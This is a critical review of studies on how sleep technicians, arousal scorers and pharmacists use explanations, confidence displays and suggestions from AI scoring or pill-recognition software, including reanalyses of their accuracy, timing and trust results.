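Eight technicians wanted explanations that referred to the EEG patterns in the scoring manual. They had trained on the manual's rules, and one suspected that some programs followed different ones. Another wanted to check that the software used appropriate features, such as spindles or the size of the alpha waves. A third asked for "grounds that convince me". That is a different request, because evidence for a label may be enough to convince a reviewer, but a proper check also needs the evidence against it.

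The interviews probably overstate the demand for explanations. In one sample question, the interviewers asked the technicians to imagine reviewing machine scorings and say in which context they would want explanations, which implies that they would want them somewhere. The complaint about missing explanations seems to answer a more open question about what was wrong with existing programs. But the two researchers who ran the interviews had also helped create the explainable network behind the tool, and the technicians may have sensed which answers were welcome.

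### Three kinds of evidence and their displays

To learn which patterns technicians use, the researchers watched one of the senior technicians score epochs in hour-long weekly sessions over a month. The technician thought aloud while scoring, then went back over the labels and gave detailed reasons for them. The researchers sorted the evidence into three kinds and later designed a display for each.

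| What the technician looks for | Example | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pattern is present | A spindle or K-complex, which points to N2 | A box around the pattern on the trace |
| How much of the epoch it fills | Slow waves in more than a fifth of the epoch, which makes it N3 | A row of blocks, one for each slow wave |
| How it changes | Alpha waves that shrink as wakefulness gives way to N1 | A filled curve that rises and falls with the alpha activity |

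The same technician then met the researchers for two hours a week over two months to design the tool. Its network, TRIER, reads a single EEG channel and uses waveform filters of the kind described earlier. Some filters mixed recognisable waves with noise, so the technician asked for cleaner ones. The researchers removed fast activity from the slow-wave filters and blanked out everything around the spindle in the spindle filter. This made the filters easier to recognise, but the displays would be less faithful to the network if its labels had depended on the parts removed.

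The technician could not use the first display, a plot of the filters' raw activations, and asked for information that fitted the scoring procedure. In response, the software marked with a block every stretch where the slow-wave filter's activation passed a threshold. Technicians usually count slow waves by hand, and the technician could now count the blocks instead. A fourth display used saliency to highlight in pink the parts of the trace that most influenced the network.

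An early version of the tool had a menu that let technicians choose a pattern and see where it occurred. A technician advised against it because scoring an epoch usually takes five to ten seconds, and an easy one can take just one second. The technician expected colleagues to skip the menu and score the epoch on their own. Showing every kind of information at once made the screen hard to read, so the researchers showed only the displays relevant to the label the software had assigned.

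This saves time but hides some of the evidence against a wrong label. Hwang and colleagues list slow-wave blocks only for epochs labelled N3. If an N3 epoch contains a spindle and the software labels it N2, the tool draws a box around the spindle but leaves out the blocks that would show the mistake. An N2 epoch wrongly labelled N3 is easier to catch because its row of blocks might be suspiciously short.

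### The test with nine technicians

The technician who had helped with the design did not take part in the test. The other nine scored recordings from a public collection of 100 people with signs of sleep disorders, recorded at a hospital in Coimbra, Portugal. The researchers had trained the network on recordings from 80 of these people and took the test material from ten others. The technicians scored 15-minute segments, each with at least one change of stage, and single epochs shown on their own. The single epochs were a stress test, since technicians normally get a good deal of help from the epochs before and after.

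Each technician scored every epoch twice, once with the full tool and once without the explanations. In the readings without explanations, the technicians had black-box assistance for part of the material and no machine labels for the rest. The order of the two readings was random, with a break between them so that the technicians would not remember their answers.

The table gives macro-F1 out of 100. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and the researchers had set the significance threshold at .05.

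| Compared with | Technicians and material | Without the tool | With the tool | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | All nine, all material | 60.22 | 61.31 | .09 |
| Labels alone | Under five years' experience, all material | 56.75 | 60.59 | .05 |
| Labels alone | All nine, isolated epochs | 46.55 | 50.28 | .03 |
| No machine labels | All nine, all material | 43.23 | 68.04 | .004 |
| No machine labels | Under five years' experience | 39.52 | 70.58 | .05 |

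These scores look poor partly because one error can sharply lower macro-F1 on a short segment. Suppose a segment has 20 epochs of N2, nine of N3 and one of N1, and the technician labels the N1 epoch as N2. The macro-F1 falls to 66, although 29 of the 30 labels are right.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the labels. The whole tool improved on unaided scoring by about 25 points, while adding explanations to the labels improved scoring by about one point. The two comparisons used different recordings, so one gain can't be subtracted from the other, but the gap is very large. Agreement between technicians followed a similar pattern. Their average κ rose from 0.35 without machine labels to 0.77 with the tool, but only from 0.57 to 0.60 when explanations were added to the labels. On isolated epochs, explanations raised κ from 0.51 to 0.57. As in other studies of machine-assisted scoring,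 some of this agreement may come from technicians accepting the same suggestions.

The less experienced technicians gained nearly four points from the explanations, more than the group as a whole. If each technician contributed equally to the averages, the five senior technicians must have lost about a point, from roughly 63 to 62. Hwang and colleagues suggest that experienced technicians score sleep without consciously working through the EEG features, so explanations may distract them. A loss this small could also be due to chance.

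### The wrong labels that stayed

Explanations did not help the technicians notice wrong labels, which is the important result for mandatory review. The technicians detected 28.5% of the errors both with and without explanations. The researchers had deliberately included epochs that the network mislabelled, expecting faulty explanations to give the errors away. The technicians changed about 16% of the wrong labels they detected to the right stage, again with little difference between the conditions.

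The published figures for detection are inconsistent. The network mislabelled 121 of the 392 test epochs, but Hwang and colleagues give the detection rate as 112 of 392 (28.5%), which is a share of all epochs rather than of the mislabelled ones. If the technicians noticed 112 of the 121 errors, the rate was 93%, and no explanation could have raised it much. If they noticed 28.5% of the 121, they caught about 34 errors and missed 87, leaving plenty of room for improvement. The second reading is more likely, because the rates for the less experienced technicians are also close to 30%.

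The results for those four technicians are also inconsistent. On average, they noticed 27.2% of the wrong labels without explanations and 30.5% with them, and the share they changed to the right stage rose from 12.9% to 16.7%. But the effect size for this second change is −1, which means that all four technicians changed in the same direction, and the minus sign should mean that they got worse. Either the averages or the sign must be wrong. If the averages are right, all four corrected more errors with the explanations, but that would happen by chance one time in 16.

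The P values for accuracy are also unreliable. The results section gives .09 for all nine technicians and .05 for the less experienced ones, but the discussion gives about .17 and .02. Both groups have the same reported test statistic and number of paired scores, although one is a subset of the other. The statistics also fit one-sided tests, which count only an improvement as evidence. Two-sided tests would give about .10 for the less experienced technicians and .05 for the isolated epochs. An earlier abstract by Hwang and colleagues reported a larger gain for the whole group, from 60.20 to 62.71. A small benefit for less experienced technicians is plausible on these numbers, but it isn't reason enough for a laboratory to buy software.

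### What the technicians thought of the tool

In interviews after the test, seven of the nine technicians said the tool had helped them review the labels. They found important patterns faster with the boxes and highlights, and could count blocks instead of slow waves. Five used the alpha curve when they were unsure whether a change in alpha waves was large enough to matter. Even one of the dissatisfied technicians found it useful for that.

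The two who did not find the tool helpful were both senior. One was strict about what counts as a slow wave and thought the software marked far too many. The other was used to scoring fast under time pressure and preferred to look only at the recording. Hwang and colleagues suggest letting users adjust the sensitivity of the pattern detectors, which would address the first complaint but be of little use to the second person.

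The explanations also changed how technicians reacted to labels they disagreed with. One said that, without explanations, they might have concluded that the AI was inaccurate. With explanations, the technician found some of the AI's reasons convincing and looked at the recording again to see whether their own reasoning was strong enough to overrule it. This second look is valuable when the software is right, but a convincing explanation for a wrong label can lead the technician to leave it uncorrected. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations made labels more convincing but did not reveal the doubtful ones, and suggest adding a measure of the model's uncertainty.

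A useful explanation might direct technicians to evidence they know how to read but have overlooked. Several technicians normally ignored sawtooth waves, an EEG pattern of REM sleep, because eye movements are easier to spot. When the tool marked these waves, the technicians could tell some REM epochs from N1.

In the other example, a technician noticed that the software sometimes mislabelled sweat artefacts, which are slow drifts in the signal, as slow waves. After that, the technician looked closely at the marked stretches whenever the label was N3, and could separate real deep sleep from contaminated epochs. The technician had learned about a general weakness in the software from local explanations. This kind of learning could help over many nights, but a test with short segments gives people little time for it.

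### How far the design and test can be trusted

One technician shaped both the list of evidence and the displays. Most of that technician's advice agrees with the scoring manual, but the complaint about excessive slow-wave markings shows that some colleagues apply the manual more strictly than others. Another technician might also have asked for a display of evidence against the label.

The network and its explanations used only the EEG, and most of the technicians struggled to judge the epochs that the software labelled as REM. Some of the benefit on those epochs may therefore come from the restriction to EEG, since a technician with a full recording has less need for sawtooth waves to identify REM.

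The short segments leave out most of a real review. The researchers excluded stretches without a change of stage, which left the harder parts of the night, where explanations are most likely to help. The network was also wrong on 31% of the test epochs, so the technicians saw errors far more often than they would with better software. When reviewing a full night, they would check hundreds of mostly correct labels and might stop reading the explanations long before the end.

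Nobody measured how long the technicians took. This is a serious gap, because time was the reason for dropping the menu, and the technicians mainly praised the tool for reducing their work. Without times, a laboratory can't tell whether a gain of one point is worth having.

The technicians also knew when they were seeing explanations and could guess that the researchers hoped the explanations would help. Looxid Labs, the Seoul company where part of the team worked, helped fund the study. The company's involvement weakens the favourable interviews as evidence, but it is less likely to explain the unfavourable detection result.

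### What later reviewers and their supervisors want

In newer interviews, sleep technologists put less emphasis on reasons and more on accuracy. Holm, Jouan and colleagues (2024), in *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight*, interviewed three technologists for half an hour each. The technologists had just used a form of selective review, checking only the epochs that the software marked as uncertain.

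All three thought the approach was promising and wanted a more accurate algorithm. One had hoped it would save time but concluded that it was "not good enough". Another thought it might already be as accurate as it can be, given how much human scorers disagree with each other. They may have judged it by different standards, since a technologist who compares the software with their own labels will count every disagreement as an error.

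One of the three technologists asked for "the percentage of the prediction or something like that". Holm and colleagues relate this to the growing demand for explainable AI, but a percentage is a confidence score and gives no reason for a label. It may still have been the right request, because the technologists already knew which epochs were difficult for the software and could have used a number to see how difficult.

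In the Korean interviews, before anyone had used the new tool, the technicians mostly described what would let them accept a label. Two of the technologists in the later study worried that the software's suggestion had influenced their choice of stage. The technologists in that study had worked with suggestions on doubtful epochs, where no pattern determines the stage and a suggestion can easily sway the choice. Leaving the suggested stage off the display for such epochs would remove that influence, but it would also withhold help when the suggestion was right.

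A technologist also advised the developers on how much to flag, and they adjusted the threshold to avoid marking too many epochs as uncertain. The senior technician in Korea had objected to excessive markings too. Reviewers may reasonably prefer fewer warnings, but a threshold chosen to reduce them can leave more errors unflagged.

Supervisors, who often choose the software, have other priorities. Sree Roy surveyed sleep laboratory supervisors for the trade magazine Sleep Review after the AASM's certification pilot had closed to new applicants. About 46% used free autoscoring software that came with their equipment, 17% paid for a separate product, and nearly 30% had no plans to adopt any. The percentages suggest a sample of about 24 people, so one or two different responses could change how the answers rank.

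A third of the supervisors said AASM certification would matter most in a purchase, and a quarter chose validation studies. Cost and compatibility with existing systems were each chosen by about 17%. Explanations were not among these leading factors. The question was only about what to buy, so this doesn't mean supervisors think reviewers can do without explanations.

The supervisors' greatest concern, rated 3.83 on a five-point scale, was that staff would rely too heavily on the automatic results. Reduced review of the raw data came next, at 3.71. Concern that software would perform worse than a human scorer was slightly lower, at 3.52. They seem at least as concerned about the quality of the review as about the quality of the labels, but the gaps between these ratings are small for such a sample.

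Thirty per cent saw no significant benefit in the software, and another 30% thought its main benefit was more consistent scoring. One supervisor complained that it left so much to correct that having a person score from the start would be cheaper. The Korean technicians had taken the same view when they deleted the labels.

Such complaints may partly reflect older software. Penzel and Salanitro (2025), in *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring*, consider certified programs to be as good as visual scoring for sleep stages, and expect technicians to spend more time on artefacts, patients and quality control. If they are right, the technicians now have less reason to delete every label. But many laboratories use whatever software came with their equipment, and a technician who has spent years correcting a poor program may not trust a new one just because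 it is certified.

### What reviewers can and cannot report

Interviews are a good way to learn why people don't use a tool and which parts of it don't fit their work. No offline test would have shown that the menu was too slow, or that a plot of raw activations meant nothing to a technician. Reviewers can also say which patterns they look for and in what order, although experienced ones may find it hard to describe a judgement they make in a second.

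Technicians cannot reliably say whether an explanation helps them catch errors, because they don't know about the errors they miss. A technician who accepts a wrong N2 label after seeing a box around a real spindle will remember the box as helpful. This could explain why seven technicians in the Korean test were satisfied although the detection rate did not change. The technologists who suspected they had been leaning towards the suggested stage also could not say how often they did so.

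Researchers still often ask about helpfulness directly. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects questions from earlier studies, including whether the AI was useful and whether its assistance helped the user think through the task. In one study, users rated the usefulness of different types of explanation 3.38 out of 5 on average. Such a score may predict whether people will keep a display switched on, but it gives little indication of how many wrong labels they will catch. Kraft and colleagues argue that convincing evidence needs both measured performance and users' opinions, collected where people will use the tool.

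Technicians' opinions and test results would be more useful together. After a test, a researcher could show each technician the wrong labels they had accepted and ask what would have made them question those labels. The answers would still be opinions, but they would concern the mistakes that an explanation is supposed to prevent. The researcher could then build the suggested display and test it on new recordings.

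## Experiments with professional sleep scorers

The 2022 Korean test left open whether explanations help scorers catch errors and how much time they take. Kraft and colleagues later ran a fuller experiment in which eight professional scorers marked arousals, a task on which even experienced people often disagree. The researchers varied whether the software explained its suggestions and when the scorers saw them, and measured accuracy, time and opinions.

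### Four kinds of help

Most of the eight participants worked for companies that score recordings for hospitals and sleep laboratories. All had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, and more than half had over ten. Many other experts declined, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that taking part would make their expertise public. Those who agreed may have been friendlier to AI than the profession as a whole.

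The recordings came from a collection of 113 nights at a hospital in Esslingen, Germany, and the researchers had trained the model on other nights from the same collection. Each scorer worked on recordings of four patients, from the start until 1 a.m., or about three hours of sleep per patient. For two patients, they had the model's suggestions from the start (start assistance). For the other two, they marked arousals unaided, then reviewed the recording with the suggestions in a quality-control pass. In each pair, one recording came with explanations (white-box assistance) and one without (black-box assistance). The order of the conditions varied at random between scorers, but each condition always used the same recording.

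In this experiment, a suggestion entered the final scoring only if the scorer accepted it, so overlooking a false arousal did not affect the result. In ordinary autoscoring, a false arousal goes into the report if the technologist overlooks it.

The researchers set the model to favour recall, the share of real arousals it finds, over precision, the share of its suggestions that are real. They reasoned that a scorer can dismiss a false alarm but may never notice a missed arousal. The model suggested an arousal wherever its confidence passed 0.11, although a threshold of 0.29 would have given a better F1. Four of the eight scorers later asked for a higher threshold, and one complained that the false arousals slowed the work.

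### What white-box users saw

With black-box assistance, the software shaded the stretches of the recording where it expected an arousal to begin. White-box assistance added several displays:

- an extra channel with the model's confidence at every moment and a line at the decision threshold;
- a mark at the most probable onset, and a bar with the confidence at that point;
- a DeepLIFT picture of the ten most influential channels, at three levels of detail;
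- a bar chart of overall channel importance.

The scorers got all of these together, so the experiment can't show which had an effect. They rated the confidence channel (8.5 out of 10) and the picture of the ten channels (8.4) as the most helpful, and the overall bar chart lower (7.1). Six scorers preferred the medium level of detail, two the highest, and none the lowest.

In the bar chart, the most important channels were breathing effort at the abdomen, pulse, and breathing effort at the chest. The AASM definition of an arousal depends on the EEG, so a highlighted rise in pulse cannot confirm one, although it can prompt a closer look at the EEG. One scorer remarked that the AI used very different data from what human scorers normally look at, and another wanted it to prioritize increases in EEG frequency. A third was surprised that it had marked arousals while the patient was awake.

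Kraft and colleagues used random noise as DeepLIFT's reference signal. They knew this could produce artefacts in some channels, and thought it might let the scorers recognise unfaithful explanations. Measuring whether the scorers could do so would have required explanations known to be faulty. All eight scorers called the explanations completely understandable and rated their plausibility 8.5 on average, but people can also find misleading explanations clear.

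### The same arousals against two references

Kraft and colleagues judged the scorers' work against two sets of labels. One came from the hospital's routine scoring, in which a single expert had labelled each recording. About five experts had shared this work across the whole collection, and the model was trained on their labels.

The other reference was a consensus, which the researchers built from the eight unaided scorings and the hospital's labels. They grouped marks that lay close together in time, using a gap of about ten seconds to separate the groups, and discarded any mark that only one person had made. They then estimated how likely each group was to be a real arousal, giving more weight to more reliable scorers. Suppose three scorers each mark 80% of real arousals and correctly leave 70% of the other candidates unmarked, and two of them mark a given spot. Starting from even odds,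 the calculation is:

if real: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128

if not real: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063

probability that it is real = 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.063) = 0.67

Nobody knows the scorers' true reliability, so the method estimates it from the probabilities, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats until both stop changing. Groups with a probability of at least 0.5 became consensus arousals.

The consensus covers only the two quality-control recordings, because nobody scored the other two unaided. It contains 76 arousals, while the hospital's labels contain 160 for the same stretches of sleep. The table compares the scorers' work with each reference.

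| | Arousals marked | F1, consensus | Recall / precision, consensus | F1, hospital | Recall / precision, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers unaided | 107 | 0.57 | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.56 |
| Scorers after the quality-control pass | 154 | 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.60 |
| AI alone | 210 | 0.51 | 0.96 / 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.62 |

The unaided consensus figures also include the hospital's scoring as a ninth scorer, which changes the averages only slightly.

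With the AI's help, each scorer marked about 47 more arousals on average. Against the consensus, about 13 of these were right and 34 wrong, so recall rose, precision fell and F1 stayed the same. Against the hospital's labels, about 30 were right and 17 wrong. F1 then rose for all eight scorers, by 0.13 on average (95% confidence interval 0.075 to 0.20), though none reached the AI's score. The edits were the same in both comparisons, and they improved the scoring only if the correct number of arousals is closer to 160 than to 76.

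The averages also don't show that the three best unaided scorers all did worse against the consensus after they saw the suggestions. The best of them fell from 0.70 to 0.61. Two scorers with lower unaided scores improved, one from 0.48 to 0.56 and the other from 0.56 to 0.62.

The hospital's labels favor the model, which learned that hospital's scoring habits, and the consensus favors the unaided scorers, whose own marks went into it. Kraft and colleagues consider the consensus the less biased reference, but they used the hospital's labels for their main statistical tests, including every comparison between the four kinds of help.

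It would be hard to build a better consensus from these scorers. In the same two recordings, one marked 48 arousals unaided and another marked 212. The average κ between pairs was only 0.12, though this is not comparable with the κ values for arousals in the AASM data because it covers only the places where at least two people had marked something and leaves out the long stretches that everyone left blank. Other researchers also find arousals hard to count consistently. In *Feasibility and acceptance of self-applied home type-II PSG studies*, two certified scorers assessed 41 home recordings. Their intraclass correlation was 0.97 for the apnea–hypopnea index but only 0.62 for arousals per hour.

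A laboratory that has trained its software on a house standard and wants its staff to follow it could reasonably count the shift towards the hospital's labels as a success. The scorers also became more alike, with the standard deviation of their F1 scores falling from 0.09 to 0.05. This convergence can be much stronger when people start from a complete machine scoring, as in Anderer and colleagues' work, where κ reached 0.99. But software trained on one hospital's habits would also spread any mistakes in them.

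### Where the 30% gain comes from

The most prominent result in Kraft and colleagues' paper is that explanations improved performance by about 30% in the quality-control pass. This figure refers to relative F1:

relative F1 = F1 of the scorer with AI / F1 of the AI alone

The reference here is the hospital's labels.

| Condition | Scorers' F1 | AI's F1 | Relative F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
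| Quality control, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| Quality control, without | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 min |
| From the start, without | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 min |

In the quality-control pass, relative F1 was 30% higher with explanations (0.90 against 0.69), but the scorers' actual F1 was only 13% higher (0.59 against 0.52). The rest of the gain, about half, came from the AI doing worse on the recording that came with explanations. If the scorers had reached an F1 of 0.55 on both recordings, their relative F1 would still have been 0.83 with explanations and 0.73 without.

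Kraft and colleagues divide the scorers' F1 by the AI's score because a weaker model gives scorers less help, which would make a direct comparison unfair. This concern is reasonable when scorers rely heavily on the suggestions. In the quality-control pass, however, the scorers had already scored the recording themselves, so much of their F1 came from their own work, and dividing by the AI's score probably overcorrects. Kraft and colleagues also warn that a high relative F1 may reflect trust or compliance rather than improvement.

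Even the 13% difference may have nothing to do with explanations. Since each condition had its own recording, the one with explanations may have been easier for people to score. Varying the order of the conditions protects against fatigue and practice but can't remove this problem. The researchers tried to choose recordings on which the AI performed about equally well, and over the whole night its F1 was between 0.72 and 0.77 on all four. But the scorers stopped at 1 a.m., and up to that point the AI's F1 ranged from 0.64 to 0.75. Both recordings with explanations were at the low end.

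The statistical test can't rule out this alternative. After correction for four comparisons, the P value for the 30% gain was .047, the lowest this test could give with eight people. It could be that low only if every scorer had a higher relative F1 with explanations. Chance differences among the scorers are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but an easier recording, or one on which the AI did badly, would also have raised relative F1 for all eight.

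With start assistance, relative F1 was 8% higher when explanations were shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Actual F1 was lower with explanations (0.54) than without them (0.58). Whether explanations appear to help or harm therefore depends on the measure used.

In the quality-control pass, the scorers added many arousals, generally more with explanations than without, and rarely deleted any. Half of them deleted none when they had explanations, and only one deleted any without them. The suggestions drew attention to places where the model had found an arousal, so a false arousal that only the scorer had marked did not stand out. This kind of pass is therefore better for adding missed arousals than for removing false ones.

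### Arousal counts and the timing of help

Clinicians mostly use the number of arousals per hour, so Kraft and colleagues also compared each scorer's total with the hospital's. On this measure, the timing of the assistance seemed to matter more than explanations. Scorers undercounted by 43% with assistance from the start and no explanations, but by 14% in the quality-control pass with explanations. Averaged over both types of assistance, the quality-control pass reduced undercounting by 24 percentage points.

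The researchers also divided the AI's counting error by the scorer's, and this ratio was about four times as high for the quality-control pass. But the ratio can differ fourfold even when scorers do equally well. If they are off by 20 arousals on each of two recordings, and the AI is off by 10 on one and 40 on the other, the ratio is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second.

These comparisons of timing have the same weakness as the comparisons of explanations, because the quality-control recordings differed from those scored with start assistance. They also use only the hospital's labels. On the two quality-control recordings, the scorers' unaided average of 107 was already well above the consensus total of 76, and by the consensus standard, the quality-control pass made them overcount even more.

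A safer comparison uses each scorer's own unaided count on the same recording. The quality-control pass reduced the average error from 35 arousals to 21 when scorers had explanations, and from 31 to 27 when they did not. Kraft and colleagues tested these changes on an accuracy scale where 1 is a perfect count. Accuracy rose by 0.098 with explanations (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.22) and by 0.046 without (−0.040 to 0.12). Explanations may have doubled the benefit of the quality-control pass, but the data are compatible with no benefit from the pass, with or without explanations.

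### What the explanations cost in time

Sessions were much longer with explanations. The median rose from 38 to 66 minutes in the quality-control conditions and from 18 to 36 minutes with start assistance. If time increased in proportion to recording length, the extra 18 minutes for three hours of sleep would become 48 minutes for a full night.

The 38 and 66 minutes almost certainly include the unaided scoring as well as the second pass. Kraft and colleagues never say so outright, but they define each quality-control condition as both steps together and report the duration of the whole. They don't give a separate time for the unaided scoring, so the experiment can't show how long the second pass takes by itself or whether start assistance is faster than scoring without AI, which most laboratories would want to know.

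The study also required scorers to engage with the explanations, so some of the extra time reflects the instructions. The AI made 210 suggestions across the two quality-control recordings. If each recording had about half of them, the extra 28 minutes comes to roughly 16 seconds per suggestion. The scorers sped up after seeing a few explanations, and some took about as long with them as without. In routine work a scorer could skip most explanations, but the accuracy results come from scorers who were told to read them and may not hold for someone who doesn't.

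Scorers' impressions of their own speed were unreliable. One said the work went much faster with explanations. This scorer was 1.5 times as fast with start assistance but took about twice as long in the quality-control pass.

### Trust and the five-minute scorer

The scorers liked the explanations. They rated their trust in the AI 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring 8.4. White-box assistance also got higher ratings for usefulness (9.0 against 7.4) and ease of checking (8.8 against 7.8). Seven of the eight scorers would use the system as it was or with small changes. But a trust rating of 8.8 looks high for a model whose suggestions were wrong 38% of the time by the hospital's standard and 65% by the consensus.

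Six of the eight scorers preferred getting suggestions from the start. One cited speed and confidence, and another warned that early suggestions might tempt newcomers. Kraft and colleagues propose giving suggestions from the start for routine scoring, and using a second, quality-control pass for audits, training and difficult cases. This division makes practical sense because the second pass takes time, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that it makes scoring more accurate.

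One scorer finished the session with start assistance and no explanations in five minutes by looking only at the flagged events and accepting nearly all of them. Measured against the hospital's count, this scorer had the best result in that condition. The AI happened to perform well on this recording, but over the full night it missed 41 of the hospital's 233 arousals, which a scorer who looks only at flagged events would not find.

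The same scorer said that the AI had marked 95% of the arousals correctly. On the quality-control recordings, this person had marked 212 arousals unaided, more than anyone else, and had 311 after seeing the AI's suggestions, nearly twice the hospital's total. This way of working would have seemed efficient from the five-minute result alone.

### Right and wrong suggestions in ScoreCraft

In *World of ScoreCraft*, Holm and colleagues had the same 16 technologists score the same hour of sleep with and without suggestions, which avoids the problem of different recordings. They provided no explanations or confidence scores, so the experiment measures the influence of the suggestions alone.

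The hour had 120 epochs and existed in two versions, because one person had worn standard PSG equipment and a self-applied home device at the same time. Each technologist scored both versions, then scored them again a week later. In one of the two rounds for each version, a suggested stage appeared on half of the epochs. All the suggestions came from one human technologist, but half carried a robot symbol and half a scientist symbol. To imitate an imperfect assistant, the researchers changed 20% of the suggestions to stages that scorers commonly confuse with the original.

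The reference was the majority label of the 16 technologists when they scored the standard recording unaided. The table shows how often they matched it.

| Suggestion on the epoch | Standard recording | Self-applied device |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| Correct | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Wrong | 82.1% | 74.2% |

Wrong suggestions seemed to do more harm on the self-applied device. Holm and colleagues think the technologists may have deferred to the suggestions more often because most of them had never scored the device's signals before.

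However, the table probably exaggerates the influence of both correct and wrong suggestions. The technologist who supplied them had matched the majority on only 76% of epochs. After the researchers added errors, 32% of the suggestions were wrong for the standard recording and 42% for the self-applied device. Many wrong suggestions therefore appeared on epochs that are hard to score, where accuracy would have been low anyway, and correct ones tended to appear on easier epochs. This design allows a fairer test, which would compare accuracy on the same epoch with and without the suggestion.

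Even so, the technologists rejected most of the wrong suggestions. On the standard recording, they entered the reference label on 82% of epochs with a wrong suggestion, so they must have overridden at least that many. The Korean technicians appear to have noticed far fewer errors, roughly 28%, but the ScoreCraft technologists had to enter a stage for every epoch and so could not let a wrong suggestion through by doing nothing. The researchers had also chosen an hour with clean signals.

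Over whole sessions, suggestions made no clear difference to accuracy on the standard recording. On the self-applied device, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Given the mix of correct and wrong suggestions, accuracy on the epochs with a suggestion should have been about 82%. Either the technologists did much worse on the other epochs in the same sessions, or the published figures are inconsistent.

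The suggestions slowed scoring slightly. Technologists took about 1.9 seconds per epoch on the standard recording without suggestions and 2.0 seconds with them. Epochs with wrong suggestions took longest, at about 2.2 seconds. Holm and colleagues estimate that suggestions could save 17 minutes on a night that takes two hours to score, but they base this on the 0.3-second difference between epochs with correct and wrong suggestions. A laboratory deciding whether to introduce suggestions would instead need to compare scoring with and without them.

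The robot and scientist symbols made no significant difference to accuracy. When suggestions on the standard recording were correct, the odds of an accurate label were 1.2 times as high with the robot symbol, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 1.90, so a moderate bias for or against AI remains possible.

### What samples of this size can establish

If explanations made no difference, all eight scorers would still change in the same direction in about one experiment in 128. Eight scorers are therefore enough to detect a large, consistent effect, such as the shift towards the hospital's labels after they saw the AI's suggestions. They are too few to measure the size of a modest effect or to show that there is no effect. One unusual scorer can also change the average a lot. Without the five-minute scorer, the average number of arousals after the quality-control pass would have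 been 132 instead of 154.

The small number of recordings is a more serious limit. Kraft and colleagues used one recording for each of their four conditions, so they could not tell whether explanations caused the differences between recordings. Eighty scorers instead of eight would have made the estimates of those differences more precise, but would not have solved this problem. Holm and colleagues avoided it by using a single hour of sleep, but a harder hour or a sicker patient might have given different results.

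Kraft and colleagues could have avoided much of the problem by rotating the recordings. With eight scorers and four recordings, two people could have scored each recording under each condition with the same total workload. Each condition would then have included both the easy and the hard recordings. Researchers could also add a quality-control pass in which scorers review their own work without AI, because some of the improvement may come from a second look.

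## Experiments with pharmacists, radiologists and other clinicians

Experiments on pharmacists' final check can measure directly whether a display helps a mandatory reviewer catch errors, because the pills in a bottle either match the prescription or they don't. In sleep scoring, nobody can say for certain who is right when scorers disagree about an arousal. Experiments in hospital medicine and radiology have larger samples than those in pharmacy, but the right answer there also depends on expert judgement.

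### Pharmacists checking filled bottles

Some pharmacies use a robot to count pills into a bottle, and a pharmacist compares the contents with a reference picture before the patient gets them. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 US pharmacists do this check on a computer, accepting or rejecting each bottle. Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from an AI that recognises pills.

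The advice came in two forms, with 15 pharmacists assigned to each. One group saw four checkboxes, for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. Four green boxes meant accept, and a red one meant reject. Lester and colleagues call this black-box AI, although a red box for the imprint already gives the pharmacist something to check. The other group saw the same boxes and a histogram of the model's confidence. The model had estimated the probability of its answer 50 times, with random parts of its network switched off each time. A tall green peak meant high confidence, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant low confidence.

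The model is normally right about 98.5% of the time, but the researchers chose many images on which it failed so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. They report that it was 79% accurate in the experiment. Its advice was right for 82 of the 100 bottles, because three times it misidentified the drug in a misfilled bottle but still recommended rejecting the bottle.

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The pharmacists working alone saw different images, so their figures are for all correctly filled or all misfilled bottles.

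| Bottle | AI's advice | Bottles per 100 | No AI | Checkboxes | Checkboxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept | 60 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Correct | Reject | 16 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| Misfilled | Reject | 22 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Misfilled | Accept | 2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| All | | 100 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 93.1 |

The checkbox group had the best overall accuracy, but the histogram group did better in three of the four situations. The checkbox group's lead came entirely from the 60 easy bottles, where the robot and the AI were both right.

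Missing a misfilled bottle is the error that matters most to the patient. Each group reviewed 360 misfilled bottles with AI advice. The histogram group missed about 18 and the checkbox group about 34, while pharmacists without AI missed nearly one in five. Most of the histogram's advantage came from bottles that the AI had flagged. When the AI approved a misfilled bottle, the histogram group caught 25 of 30 and the checkbox group 23. That difference of two decisions is too small to support Lester and colleagues' conclusion that the histogram protects against this kind of bad advice.

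General caution explains part of the advantage. The histogram group also rejected about 86 of 1,140 correct bottles, compared with 52 in the checkbox group, or two more needless rejections for each extra misfill caught. The ratio would be much worse in a pharmacy, where misfills are rare. If 15 in 1,000 bottles were misfilled and the AI's advice were always right, then at the rates in the table, adding the histogram would catch 0.6 more misfills per 1,000 bottles and cause 50 more needless rejections. A pharmacy might still accept this, since a second look takes little time and a wrong drug can put someone in hospital.

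The histogram group was also faster than the checkbox group in all four situations, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. The checkboxes alone never saved time compared with working unaided. Both groups were slowest when the AI wrongly rejected a correct bottle, taking 7.6 seconds with the histogram and 9.3 without it. The two groups were made up of different people, and the histogram group was about seven years younger on average, so the display may not explain its speed.

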